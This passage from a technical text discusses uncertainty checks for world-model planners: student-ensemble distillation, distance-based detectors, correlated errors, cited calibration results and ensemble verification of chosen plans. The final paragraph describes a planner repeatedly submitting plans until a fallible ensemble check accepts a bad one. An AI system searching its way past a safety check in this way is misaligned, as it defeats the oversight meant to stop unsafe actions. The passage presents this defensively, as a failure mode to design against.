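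All the designs that use the ensemble save computation but not memory, because the ten members have to stay loaded alongside the student. A doubtful input also requires 11 units of computation when it arrives, so the hardware must have enough capacity for that peak.

A distance-based detector that compares each input with 50,000 stored vectors of 512 numbers needs about 26 million multiplications per input, far fewer than a large image network. The detector should use features from a different network, since both it and the student would otherwise miss an input that the student's body maps close to familiar ones. Developers also can't assume that the student's and detector's errors are independent. If the student misses 40% of dangerous inputs and the detector misses 30%, both would miss 12% if their errors were independent, but they could both miss as many as 30%.

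The evidence for such detectors is mixed. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested a score that gave equal weight to disagreement and distance from the training data. The combined score ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone on the models used to develop it, but worse on two other kinds of model. For one of these, the rank correlation with error was 0.776 for disagreement, 0.756 for the combined score and 0.521 for distance. This is a reason to keep a distance alarm separate instead of averaging it into the student's score, and to retest it on each new model.

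For planners, the detector has to use the action as well as the state. In the simulated car experiment, a filter based on how common the predicted state was in the training data detected only 56% of unsafe states, while one based on the state and action together detected 87%.

Running the full ensemble on every input removes the student's copying errors, but the safety argument is still incomplete because the ensemble's own uncertainty estimates can be wrong. Vakalis found that disagreement among five world models had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their error when the actions came from a trained agent, but 0.027 when the actions were random. In the robot model that Singh tested, only 4.6% of errors after 100 steps were within one standard deviation of the ensemble's prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal distribution.

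Ensemble disagreement can also be misleading in long rollouts of world models. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts from unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar latent states. The ensemble's disagreement then fell while its predictions became less accurate. The evidence for the drift comes partly from plots of example rollouts, but if the drift is common, even a student that matched the ensemble perfectly would have low uncertainty where predictions were poor.

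Another compromise, which the experiments above didn't test, is for a planner to search with the student and check only the chosen plan with the ensemble. If the planner compares 9,000 candidate plans, this takes 9,010 rollouts with a ten-member ensemble, compared with 90,000 for running every member on every candidate. The ensemble still checks each plan before the system acts on it, including plans for which the student predicts low uncertainty.

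Using the ensemble to check the planner's plans works only if the planner can't keep submitting plans until one is accepted. If the ensemble wrongly accepts one bad plan in 100, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 different bad plans. The system should therefore switch to its safe fallback after a small, fixed number of rejections.
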